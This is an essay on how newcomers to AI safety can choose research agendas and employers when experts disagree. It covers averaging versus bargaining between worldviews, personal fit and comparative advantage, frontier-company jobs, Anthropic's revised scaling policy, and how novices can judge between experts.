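Nanda gives his ten researchers equal weight and picks between them at random. Richard Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) proposes a more general way to act on several worldviews at once. The usual method is to estimate how accurate each worldview is, average their probabilities, and base decisions on the averages. Ngo thinks this combines the worldviews too early, before anyone has worked out what to do under each one.

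Suppose one adviser thinks you would very likely get into MIT and very likely regret going. Another thinks you have almost no chance of getting in but would probably be happy there. If you average their opinions on each point, you seem to have a fair chance of getting in and a fair chance of being happy there. Neither adviser thinks your prospects are that good, and both would tell you not to put much effort into applying.

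The same kind of averaging can also make a plan look worse than it should. In another discussion, Ngo imagined someone whose own view is that a new plan has a 90 per cent chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10 per cent chance of earning $100. The person trusts both views equally.

| | Chance of success | Payoff | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own view | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
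| Experts' view | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| Averaging chance and payoff separately | 50% | $550 | $275 |
| Averaging the two expected values | – | – | $455 |

If the plan costs $300 to try, one method says to go ahead and the other says not to. To see why they differ, multiply out the averages:

0.5 × $550 = ¼ × ($900 + $10 + $90 + $100) = $275

The $900 and the $10 come from the two real views. The $90 comes from combining the person's own 90 per cent with the experts' $100, and the other $100 comes from combining the experts' 10 per cent with the person's own $1,000. Nobody holds either of these mixed views, but they get half the weight. For two equally trusted views, with chances p₁ and p₂ and payoffs v₁ and v₂, the gap between the methods is

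(p₁ − p₂)(v₁ − v₂) / 4

which here is 0.8 × $900 / 4, or $180. When the view that is more hopeful about success also expects the larger payoff, averaging separately undervalues the plan. When the view that is more hopeful about success expects the smaller payoff, as in the MIT example, it overvalues the plan.

Ngo concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. That goes further than the example does. The person he was arguing with replied that the chance of success often depends on the payoff, and that ordinary probability can handle this. Someone who sees a corner sticking out of the ground may think it is either a treasure chest or a huge boulder, and that a chest would be easier to dig up. They should multiply the chance that it is treasure by the chance of digging it up if it is treasure, and then by what the treasure is worth. Treated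 the same way, Ngo's example gives

0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $455

A careful person can get the right answer by assigning each worldview a probability and keeping each worldview's estimates together. Another commenter questioned Ngo's claim that people who defy a consensus and turn out to be right tend to create more value. For example, if a pilot tries a landing method that 99 per cent of pilots consider unreasonable, success may gain very little, while failure may kill everyone on board.

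Ngo's later argument doesn't depend on this mistake. He accepts that people could combine only the final expected values, but sees other problems with doing so. If changing the culture is best under one worldview and technical research is best under another, it isn't clear what units to compare them in. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had a similar difficulty when comparing work on the long-term future with well-tested ways of helping the global poor. A worldview with a tiny chance of an astronomically large payoff can also outweigh all the others and determine every decision. Rescaling each worldview's values to the same average and spread doesn't fully solve this, because the result depends on how people divide up the options. For example, a trip to Paris could count as one option, or each combination of day and train could count as a separate one.

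So Ngo would combine recommendations instead. A person estimates how useful each worldview's advice is, works out which decisions matter most according to that worldview, and looks for a plan that follows some of each worldview's advice. Ngo pictures a parliament where each worldview has a delegate, whose votes depend on how much the person trusts that worldview. The chance of adopting a policy is proportional to its votes. If ten equally trusted delegates each vote for their own agenda and refuse to compromise, the parliament picks one at random, just as Nanda does. But delegates can do better by bargaining, because each can give up the decisions it cares about least in return for control of those it cares about most.

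Suppose a newcomer trusts Christiano's worldview and Soares's equally, and imagines a delegate for each negotiating over her career. Both delegates could accept a job in interpretability. Christiano's might care most about which models she works on, expecting her to learn from failures in each new generation. Soares's might care most about when she leaves, and insist that she reconsider after a year if the tools still handle only simple concepts. The delegates can agree to these terms without settling whether alignment methods would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

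Splitting her time between two agendas would be a worse choice. Ngo says a budget can be divided among worldviews that disagree about how to spend it, because half the money usually achieves much more than half as much as all of it, since each worldview's top priorities are funded first. This assumes diminishing returns, while Nanda's example depends on increasing returns. Both can be right, since a donor can easily fund two agendas but a researcher who spends half the week on each may not get far with either. Ngo's proposal therefore works best for donors and for the many smaller decisions within a job.

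Ngo would also give advisers more credit for predictions that were new and roughly right than for precisely calibrated ones. An adviser who never believes extreme claims will usually be right but may miss the one or two opportunities that mattered most, and an overconfident adviser may still rank the options correctly. He admits that people usually have little evidence about the quality of advice, because an adviser may say what to do in a dozen situations when the person ends up in only one. In practice, people will often have to judge advisers by their past predictions instead.

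Ngo raises other problems with his own proposal. Two worldviews may give opposite advice about a decision that both think is very important. He answers that real life usually offers more than two options, but this helps less when someone has two job offers and a week to reply. Some worldviews should also have more say over some people, such as those whose skills only one worldview values highly. Ngo suggests imagining that the delegates bargain before they know whose decisions they will influence, but says that the details are an open problem. To bargain well, the delegates would also have to understand each other, yet the proposal is meant for people who don't understand the worldviews well enough to combine them. He replies that people find negotiation intuitive, so even a rough version should help.

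Ngo thinks people will usually give their own worldview more influence under this method than Lewis would allow, because they know how to apply it to their own situation. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't make the worldview more likely to be true. A newcomer's half-formed opinions may get most of the votes because she can't work out what Christiano would advise.

### Merging worldviews piece by piece

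When Ngo posted the proposal on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, one commenter liked the problem but thought the solution was "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that most worldviews are local, each consisting of a few claims about how some part of the world works, so a person can usually combine claims from different worldviews. The commenter thought that real conflicts are rare and should be resolved by examining the reasoning behind each claim, and that Ngo was instead collecting each worldview's recommendations and ignoring the reasons for them.

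Ngo agreed that this works for academic disciplines such as economics and biology, but he was thinking of broader worldviews, whose holders disagree even about subjects they haven't studied. An environmentalist may know few details about the economy, and a free-market economist few about the environment, but each is confident that the details would support their view. Yudkowsky makes few predictions about particular parts of the alignment problem, but he is confident that the parts can't all turn out the way a solution requires. Christiano thinks they can. Combining those two claims quickly leads to a contradiction, but the two men's practical advice might be almost entirely consistent.

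The commenter replied that contradictions like this are normal. Suppose one person's rule is that two things needed for an easy solution never occur together, and another's is that some general method solves most problems. Both rules may have worked well in many other areas, but at least one must fail for alignment. Until someone finds out which, the accurate answer is "I don't know", and forcing a different one would only hide the mistake.

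Ngo didn't object to that. He also opposed forcing an answer, which he thinks people do when they average probabilities, but people sometimes have to act before they know the answer. By the end, the commenter thought the two of them might not really disagree. The remaining question was mostly about time, and the commenter thought people with little of it can still learn something about the reasons behind a worldview, especially if they know which parts to look at. The newcomer with the lie detector has a list of such parts. She could spend a few weeks studying whether detectors keep working as models improve, then bargain over whatever she still can't settle when she has to answer the job offer.

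### Deferring by role

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) thinks people should defer less as they learn more. Someone who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but someone who has spent thousands of hours repairing cars may know more than the mechanic about a rare engine part. Joey applies this to two imaginary donors. John has read one book on effective altruism and gives to charities that GiveWell recommends, which Joey thinks is ideal for him. Sally has worked in the movement for years and spends several dozen hours investigating opportunities that few others know about. Joey thinks it is a real loss when she then gives her money to professional grantmakers because they have even more experience.

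How much someone should defer depends on their job as well as their experience. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, separates deferring to someone because they know better from deferring because they are in charge. An engineer can build what a research lead asks for and still think another design is better. Cotton-Barratt would like more people to take jobs on agendas they don't fully believe in, as long as they keep their own opinions and say when they are following instructions. If nobody is willing to do this, he thinks, leaders will pressure staff to share the leaders' beliefs, which coordinates people less well and does more damage to how they think. Staff can also slip into believing something their employer meant only as a working assumption.

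Emrik, who commented on Cotton-Barratt's essay, distinguished three roles. The last column applies them to alignment.

| Role | How far to defer | Example in alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-maker | As much as improves the decision | A funder choosing between two agendas |
| Expert | Very little, so that other people can safely rely on the expert's independent opinion | A researcher whom newcomers ask about interpretability |
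| Explorer | Little, even at some cost in accuracy | A theorist working on an idea that nobody else has tried |

Explorers can still learn from people they trust. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggested that they defer to others on what is worth investigating, but not on the answer. If someone they trust holds a surprising view, they would make a note to look into the same things, using their own judgment throughout.

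Emrik didn't expect anyone to fit a single role all the time. A newcomer choosing between job offers is a decision-maker, and can reasonably give a lot of weight to Christiano, Soares and anyone else who knows more. If an experiment fails six months later and she looks for an idea her supervisor hasn't had, she is an explorer. When the next newcomer asks her whether the agenda is any good, she becomes an expert in a small way. If she joined because Christiano recommended it, she should say so, because the newcomer may otherwise treat her opinion and his as independent.

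## Choosing by personal fit and by organisation

A newcomer with two job offers may ask everyone she trusts, weigh their answers, and still think the two agendas are about equally promising. She can usually find out which job she would be good at much sooner than which agenda is better. Shlegeris learned from a month's trial that he didn't suit Christiano's team, but he couldn't settle his doubts about takeoff so quickly.

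### Skill, fit and comparative advantage

Suppose that Ana and Ben are looking for jobs, and that an experimental agenda and a theoretical agenda each have one vacancy. The table gives the number of useful results each person would produce in five years.

| | Experimental agenda | Theoretical agenda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 |

Ana has more absolute skill, because she would produce more than Ben in either job. Experiments are the better personal fit for both of them, because each would produce more there than in theory. But Ana's comparative advantage is in theory, where she is three times as productive as Ben, compared with 1.25 times in experiments. Together they produce 14 results if Ana takes the theory job and Ben takes the experimental one, but 12 if they swap.

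This assumes that a theoretical result is worth as much as an experimental one and that both vacancies need filling. If the experimental agenda could hire them both, they would produce 18 results there. Ana should then choose theory only if a theoretical result is worth more than about 1.7 experimental ones (10/6), and Ben only if it is worth more than four. So if theory becomes more valuable, Ana should move before Ben, but she still has to judge how valuable theory is.

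Fit also depends on what people enjoy. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris said he gives projects he would really enjoy a twofold or threefold bonus when comparing projects. That makes sense if he works much better on them, but it counts his enthusiasm twice if his estimate of how well he would do already includes it.

Newcomers seldom know who else might take a job or how good that person would be. They can ask the employer, much as Shlegeris asked Christiano. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, warns in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) against relying much on comparisons with a likely replacement, because it thinks it's usually too hard to work out what would happen if someone turned a job down. An offer is at least some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate.

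### Reconstructing Shlegeris's decision

Shlegeris said he "crunched some numbers" after hearing Christiano's estimate of "four times", but he didn't publish them, so the calculation here is a reconstruction.

Suppose that if Christiano's worldview is right, working with him is worth 4 and working at MIRI is worth 1. If MIRI's worldview is right, working at MIRI is worth r and working with Christiano is worth 1. Write p for the chance that MIRI is right. MIRI is then the better choice if

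pr + (1 − p) > p + 4(1 − p)

which simplifies to r > 3/p − 2.

| Chance that MIRI is right | Where the chance comes from | r must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | Treating two people out of three as a two-thirds chance | 2.5 |
| 60% | Three independent judges, each right 60% of the time | 3 |
| 8/15, or about 53% | The same, but one of the two MIRI judges copies the other half the time | 3.6 |
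| 50% | No information either way | 4 |
| 1/3 | Thinking Christiano is twice as likely to be right | 7 |

With a two-thirds chance that MIRI was right, Shlegeris could reasonably have gone there even if the job would be only three times as useful as working with Christiano in the world where MIRI was right. At even odds, three times would not have been enough. If, after moving towards Christiano's view, he gave MIRI only a one in three chance, staying made sense only if his work there would be more than seven times as useful if MIRI was right.

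His fit for MIRI could easily have decided the matter. For an engineer for whom r is only 2, with a two-thirds chance that MIRI is right, a job at MIRI is worth 1.67 on average and a job with Christiano is worth 2. If the engineer were just over 20 per cent more productive at MIRI than these figures assume, MIRI would be the better choice.

The calculation assumes that a unit of value represents the same reduction in risk whether or not MIRI is right. If MIRI is right, perhaps nearly every plan fails and a good year's work reduces the risk by half as much as it would if MIRI were wrong. With a two-thirds chance that MIRI is right, r would then have to exceed 4 instead of 2.5. If a good year's work mattered twice as much in MIRI's world, r would have to exceed only 1.75. Nobody has a reliable way to compare the value of a year's work in the two cases.

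It's also unclear what Christiano meant by "four times". He may have been giving an overall estimate that allowed for the chance that MIRI was right, in which case the figure for his own worldview should be higher than four. There was also a third option, since Shlegeris told the students that Christiano would probably think he should quit and help build the AI safety movement instead.

### Letting fit decide

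Nanda thinks nearly every AI safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding, even when he considers the agenda worthless. He also thinks each of these researchers needs enough staff to carry out the agenda well. If he is right, a newcomer can pick the agenda that suits her best and defer to its leader about the rest. She doesn't have to be sure it's the best agenda, because she is helping ensure that somebody tries it properly.

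A good supervisor can also be a reason to choose an agenda. One AI governance researcher, then near the end of a doctorate, estimated that 80 to 100 per cent of a new researcher's project ideas are bad, and advised newcomers to go where a respected researcher is willing to supervise them. A commenter doubted this would work in alignment. Senior people can assign parts of a problem when they agree on what the parts are, but the commenter thought the best early work in AI safety had come from people who followed their curiosity and ignored authority. Someone else, who knew the field's doctoral students, thought the advice applied to technical safety too.

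A famous researcher may have little time to supervise a newcomer. Nanda, by then leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that managing people well is a very different skill from doing good research, and that the best-known doctoral supervisors are often the worst because they are so busy. A newcomer who chooses an agenda for the supervision it offers should therefore ask the leader's current students how often they see their supervisor.

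Fit matters more if the field already has good ideas and lacks people to carry them out. One alignment researcher thinks some fairly promising agendas get little attention, and that one person could double the amount of good work on such an agenda by working quickly and well. The researcher tells people to ignore this advice if they don't think the existing agendas are promising, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who agrees with Soares that most plans miss the hard part of the problem.

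Work on a useless agenda achieves nothing, however well the agenda suits the researcher. Suppose that each of two agendas is worth 100 if its theory of change holds and nothing if it doesn't, and that a newcomer puts the chances at 30 and 20 per cent. Their expected values are 30 and 20, so she should choose the second if she would be more than 1.5 times as productive on it. If she then learned enough to lower its chance from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, she would have to be more than 30 times as productive on it to justify choosing it, and few people's productivity differs that much between two kinds of research.

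Fit should therefore matter most when a newcomer knows little about the agendas, because her estimates of their value will be close together. As she learns more, some of those estimates should diverge, and fit should matter less. A person can also be well suited to harmful work. If a job mainly speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, the world would be better off if a less capable person took it.

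### Four kinds of employer

Someone who has settled on interpretability can choose among four main kinds of organisation: frontier companies (which build the most capable AI models), non-profits, government institutes and universities. 80,000 Hours recommends each of these to some people. The table combines its advice with Nanda's.

| Employer | Examples | Main attraction | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
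| Frontier company | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The best models, a lot of computing power and strong colleagues | The company may increase the danger and influence what its staff believe |
| Non-profit | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research | Less risk of contributing to dangerous systems | Less access to the newest models |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Research and policy in the same place | Lower pay, which makes hiring harder |
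| University | Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT | Freedom to develop a new agenda | Supervision varies, and a doctorate takes years |

Someone who doesn't mind the lower pay may have a comparative advantage in government, since many equally good candidates will go to the companies. Universities suit people who want to lead their own agenda one day. Nanda thinks nobody can really stop doctoral students from working on what they like. He doesn't think they need to finish their doctorates, and he persuaded one student to leave a few years early and join his team, though he admits he is biased about whether this was right.

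80,000 Hours says "it's complicated" whether people should work at companies building powerful AI. It first published its guide to the question in 2023 and last revised it substantially in August 2024, so the comparisons between companies are out of date, but most of the advice depends more on the job than on the company. It thinks safety research, security and some policy jobs can reduce the risk from AI even at a company that increases it overall. It thinks most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and communications, mainly help the company grow and build powerful AI sooner, and it recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them.

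*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against working at any frontier company. It claims that no company has a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. A researcher who did discover something important might have signed an agreement that stops them from taking it elsewhere. Most of this follows if Soares is right about the difficulty of alignment, but someone who expects gradual progress and useful partial results has much less reason to accept it.

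Nanda partly answers the claim that one more researcher makes no difference. He says staff at large companies are busy and mostly fix existing problems, so a safety team can find useful things to do that nobody objects to and nobody else would do. He once assumed that a large company would already be doing anything safe and profitable and that nobody would let him do anything else, but he now thinks this is completely wrong. At DeepMind, a few senior people argue for safer practices, and most of the others help by showing that a method works, making it cheaper or writing the code. Managers more readily approve code that is already written.

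This shows how safety staff can change what a company does, but not whether the changes are large enough to matter. Nanda was also describing his own employer. He thinks people who join a frontier company just because they care about safety are probably doing better than nothing, but could do much better with a plan.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly investigating the risks from advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the character and behaviour its AI model, Claude, should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained why he thought this might be the best way for him to help.

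Carlsmith was sympathetic to an argument that the work was not very important. It's easy to write "do not take over the world" in such a document, but building an AI that obeys may be the hard part. If so, most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help much. But he thought that even an obedient AI could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly chosen, and that what the document said might affect how well the AI followed it. He also thought his background suited him especially well to the job. He wasn't sure the work mattered most, but his fit for it helped make it worth trying.

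He was also unsure about the employer. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, partly because he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. But he noted that a fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He would have considered the job even if he had thought the company did more harm than good, because he knew people doing what seemed to him good work at organisations he trusted less.

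Carlsmith thinks the technology has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies to try. One commenter thought the essay read like a complete justification for not joining Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. The essay doesn't settle the disagreement, because Carlsmith chose not to describe how he compared the job with his other options.

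### What an employer does to people's beliefs

Shlegeris's opinion about takeoff shifted with the people he talked to, and an employee hears mostly one side every working day. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at frontier companies because they worried that staff would change their minds under the influence of the people around them, and not for reasons they would have accepted beforehand.

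Colleagues can also have good arguments, so a change of mind may be an improvement. But most people who work at a company already believe in what it is doing. 80,000 Hours thinks that most of them describe the good it does honestly, but that a newcomer who listens only to them will still get a biased picture. It recommends keeping friends outside the company and spending time with safety researchers whose income doesn't depend on the company's success.

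Nanda finds it a bit hard to hold a very different opinion from the people around him, and says it takes active effort. He told Wiblin that anyone who finds it at least as hard as he does probably shouldn't join a company that cares little about safety. Such a company might offer more room for improvement, but he thinks it suits people who know how to get things done in organisations and can work happily with colleagues they disagree with. A newcomer may not know whether she has this kind of fit until she has held a job where she disagreed with nearly everyone.

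Carlsmith had published many of his views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can compare them with what he says later. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with the company, but he wouldn't promise to resist moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future judgment. A newcomer can also write down what she believes before she starts and what would change her mind. If her opinion has changed a year later, she can look for the argument or evidence that changed it.

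Money can affect people's judgment too. Frontier companies usually pay partly in shares, which lose value if the company slows down or fails. Carlsmith said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. That seems a fair question for anyone whose job includes judging whether a model is dangerous.

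Employees may also be less free to say what they think. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Anthropic also once had secret agreements of this kind. Carlsmith thought this was bad, but Anthropic had stopped using them by the time he joined. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there. He said that if the job stopped him from writing as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

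### Anthropic's promise to pause

Someone might have chosen Anthropic over its competitors partly because it committed in 2023 to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this commitment, which Anthropic made in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

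Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. It said in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

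Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers three situations, two of which involve models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or would greatly speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
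| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race with a careless competitor, when pausing would hurt Anthropic the most. In that case Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but thought it better to admit this openly than to make such commitments and quietly break them later.

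How much this should affect a newcomer's choice depends on how she expects AI to develop. If, like Christiano, she expects gradual progress, she may hope that weaker systems will fail visibly before stronger ones become dangerous. Those failures help only if somebody responds to them, and she can no longer count on Anthropic to stop unilaterally. She may still want to do research there, because the newest models will be the best to learn from. But she now has more reason to value government institutes and independent testers, which might help get all the companies to stop together.

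A newcomer who agrees with Soares should probably change her mind less. If dangerous abilities arrive in a sudden jump, a company may not notice that it has crossed a threshold until it's too late, so the old promise never gave her much assurance, and she had little reason to join even before the change.

If she thinks the greatest danger comes from Anthropic's less careful competitors, the change may even make Anthropic more attractive. On that view, a company that paused alone would lose its influence and do very little to reduce the danger.

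The change matters most to people who wanted to help Anthropic succeed because they expected it to stop in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's contribution to the company's success is worth 2 if it would stop at the dangerous point and −1 if it wouldn't. With a 50 per cent chance that it would stop, the contribution is worth 0.5 on average. If the new policy lowers that chance to 20 per cent, the average falls to −0.4. A salesperson who contributes nothing else would go from doing good to doing harm. A safety researcher whose results are worth another 1 would go from 1.5 to 0.6. She would still do good at Anthropic, but if she could get the same results at a non-profit, she would now do more good there.

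Carlsmith wrote his essay three months before the change. He was already wary of any case for working at Anthropic that depended on the company giving up a lot of money for safety, and he wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do. The new policy therefore weakens his reasons for joining less than it would weaken those of someone who had relied on the promise.

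### Staying or leaving

An employee who changes her mind about an agenda may be able to move to another team instead of resigning. If she does leave, she will lose some time finding and learning a new job. Suppose she loses six months and has T years of useful work left. She gains by leaving only if the new job is worth more than T/(T − 0.5) times as much per year as the old one.

| Years of useful work left | How much better the new job must be |
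| --- | --- |
| 5 | 11% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 100% |

Someone who expects AGI within a year or two therefore needs a stronger reason to move than someone who expects it in ten years. She also has less time to correct a bad choice, so she should make her first choice more carefully.

People also get better at the work they already do. A researcher who compares her current job with an alternative each year will find that her comparative advantage in the current job has grown, even if she now doubts the agenda. Some of that advantage is real, and she would be wrong to dismiss it as a sunk cost. But she could have built a similar advantage elsewhere, so she should compare how well she does in her current job with how well she would do in the new one after a year or two of practice. Shlegeris, for example, eventually moved to the kind of work he had once thought he was poorly suited to.

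High pay makes leaving harder, particularly when a company gives larger rewards to people who stay for several years. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough savings to quit, and to notice if their job changes into one they wouldn't have accepted. It has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles.

Some people have said publicly why they left an AI company. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 and founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned and complained of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but reportedly didn't provide it. These researchers could see that their employer wasn't giving them what they needed to carry out their agenda,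 so they had a reason to leave even if they still thought the agenda was right.

Carlsmith thinks if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because he has decided it's wrong to work there. Former staff of frontier companies have found such work in government and at non-profits. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's policy research and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI.

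## How an outsider can judge between experts

Someone choosing her first alignment job hasn't spent years watching an AI company's research from the inside, so advice to defer to people who know more is useful to her only if she can identify them. Deference can help her a great deal if she can judge researchers without being able to judge their research, as patients do when they choose a surgeon. Otherwise, she will have to learn a lot about alignment before she can sensibly defer to anyone.

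The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other. His novice doesn't trust her own opinions on the subject enough to mark the experts' answers, and she has to decide before she could become an expert herself. Hardwig thought that such a person could choose only on nonrational grounds. Goldman is more hopeful. She may not have either expert's reasons, but she can have reasons of her own for thinking that one of them has the better case. He suggests five kinds of evidence:

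- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of the two experts' competence, including any credentials
- the two experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### MIRI and Christiano in 2020

Suppose a newcomer in early 2020 had used this list to choose between MIRI's view and Christiano's. She couldn't have decided by following the arguments herself, partly because MIRI kept much of its research private. But Goldman thinks a novice can learn from watching experts argue even if she can't tell who is right. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other often has none, the first probably knows more.

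Christiano seems to have been very good at answering objections. Shlegeris recalls in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* that Christiano would answer any objection Shlegeris raised, list four better objections to his own position, and then answer those too. A newcomer who heard this should think better of Christiano, but it doesn't show that he would have out-argued Soares. When leaders of the rival camps argued for dozens of hours, neither side gave up its agenda. Levy (2024) warns in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who isn't good at debating, so a fluent answer is weak evidence in a field full of people who enjoy arguing.

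Counting heads favoured MIRI by two to one among the people Shlegeris considered, but the count is worth little if Soares's opinion depended on Yudkowsky's. Goldman gives an exact condition for when a second opinion adds anything. If Yudkowsky believes some claim, Soares's agreement is further evidence for it only if

P(Soares agrees | Yudkowsky believes it and it is true) > P(Soares agrees | Yudkowsky believes it and it is false)

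Suppose Soares would agree with Yudkowsky 80 per cent of the time, whether Yudkowsky was right or wrong. He would look quite independent, because he would disagree one time in five, but his agreement would be no evidence that Yudkowsky was right. If he would instead agree 80 per cent of the time when Yudkowsky was right and 60 per cent when Yudkowsky was wrong, his agreement would raise the chance that Yudkowsky was right from 50 to 57 per cent. Soares could manage this without forming his opinion separately, if he listened to Yudkowsky's reasons, looked for flaws that Yudkowsky had missed, and was ready to change his mind if he found one.

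A newcomer could ask Soares which of Yudkowsky's arguments he rejects, and why. Levy doubts that outsiders can learn much from the answer, because good researchers routinely rely on each other, as Hardwig's physicists did. An outsider would have to know a lot about the research to judge how far a MIRI researcher should rely on Yudkowsky.

Credentials would have given her evidence of skill in neighbouring fields. Christiano's doctorate showed that experts in learning theory thought he had mastered their methods, but in 2020 alignment researchers had no agreed methods to master. She could also have counted citations, which Levy considers a crude but reasonable sign of esteem. But researchers mostly cite people whom their own community takes seriously, and nobody can cite work that MIRI hasn't published.

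Christiano gave the most direct appraisal when he told Shlegeris that his work would be four times worse at MIRI. Christiano was an expert, but he also led the rival agenda. Shlegeris's own shift towards Christiano's view of the world is stronger evidence, because it happened while MIRI was paying his salary and he had good reason to want MIRI to be right. Even so, he told the students that he was still betting on MIRI being better than Christiano thought.

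Experts' interests can strongly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites work by Mark Friedberg and colleagues on published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may also have picked better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But a novice can use this kind of evidence only if one expert has more to gain than the other. MIRI lived on donations, which it might have lost if donors had come to believe that ordinary machine learning research would solve the problem. Christiano worked at OpenAI, which would have found it very inconvenient if making AI safe required a completely new approach. Each side had some reason to prefer its own view, and it's hard to say whose reason was stronger.

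Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an expert can say now whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack, especially if each question has thousands of possible answers, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. After checking a few experts' records, a novice can extend her trust to the people they train and recommend.

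In 2020 that chain had no starting point. A claim that some agenda would make AGI safe has no date by which it can be checked, and if it is wrong, the people who would have learned from the mistake may be dead. Both sides had also made predictions about ordinary machine learning, which a newcomer could check much sooner. But someone can be right about the next language model and wrong about whether alignment methods will still work after a sudden jump in capability.

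So the newcomer would have learned that both sides were clever and sincere, which she probably knew already. Levy would expect this, because he thinks people use such evidence successfully mainly to extend their trust from sources they already rightly trust to new ones. The evidence helps least when someone has no idea whom to trust, or already trusts the wrong people. He says a novice who applies the criteria with great confidence is like a scientist who makes pronouncements about someone else's field.

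### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes the worst case, which he calls a cognitive island: a field whose experts a person can recognise only if they have expertise in it themselves. A field is a cognitive island only if outsiders cannot test whether someone in it is any good and it has no links to another field that they can test.

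Anyone can see whether an axe hits the target, so axe-throwing isn't an "island", Nguyen's term for a field in which only experts can recognise other experts. He says he can't judge particle physics himself, but it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. He thinks morality and the arts are more likely to be islands. Someone with terrible moral judgment won't recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on moral experts the way engineering depends on physics.

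People outside the field can test some alignment research by using it. If a method makes today's models follow instructions more reliably, users will notice, and the companies selling the models have a reason to drop methods that don't work. But Soares and Christiano disagree about whether such methods will keep working on much more capable systems, and neither users nor companies can test that yet. Other alignment research has had little or no practical use, and it is hard to think of any industry that relied on MIRI's theory of idealised agents in 2020.

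Alignment therefore looks more like what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a field that outsiders can check only with great difficulty. One of his examples is high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Experiments on current models are easier to check than theoretical work, but that doesn't make them more likely to solve the problem.

A complete novice on an island can't find the experts, but Nguyen thinks that someone who knows a little can find them and can even tell that they know more than she does. He gives the example of a student whose adviser keeps challenging his considered opinions. The student thinks each argument over and usually decides that it is better than his own. He uses his own judgment throughout, and this pattern gives him good reason to think that the adviser knows more. Shlegeris's conversations with Christiano sound very similar.

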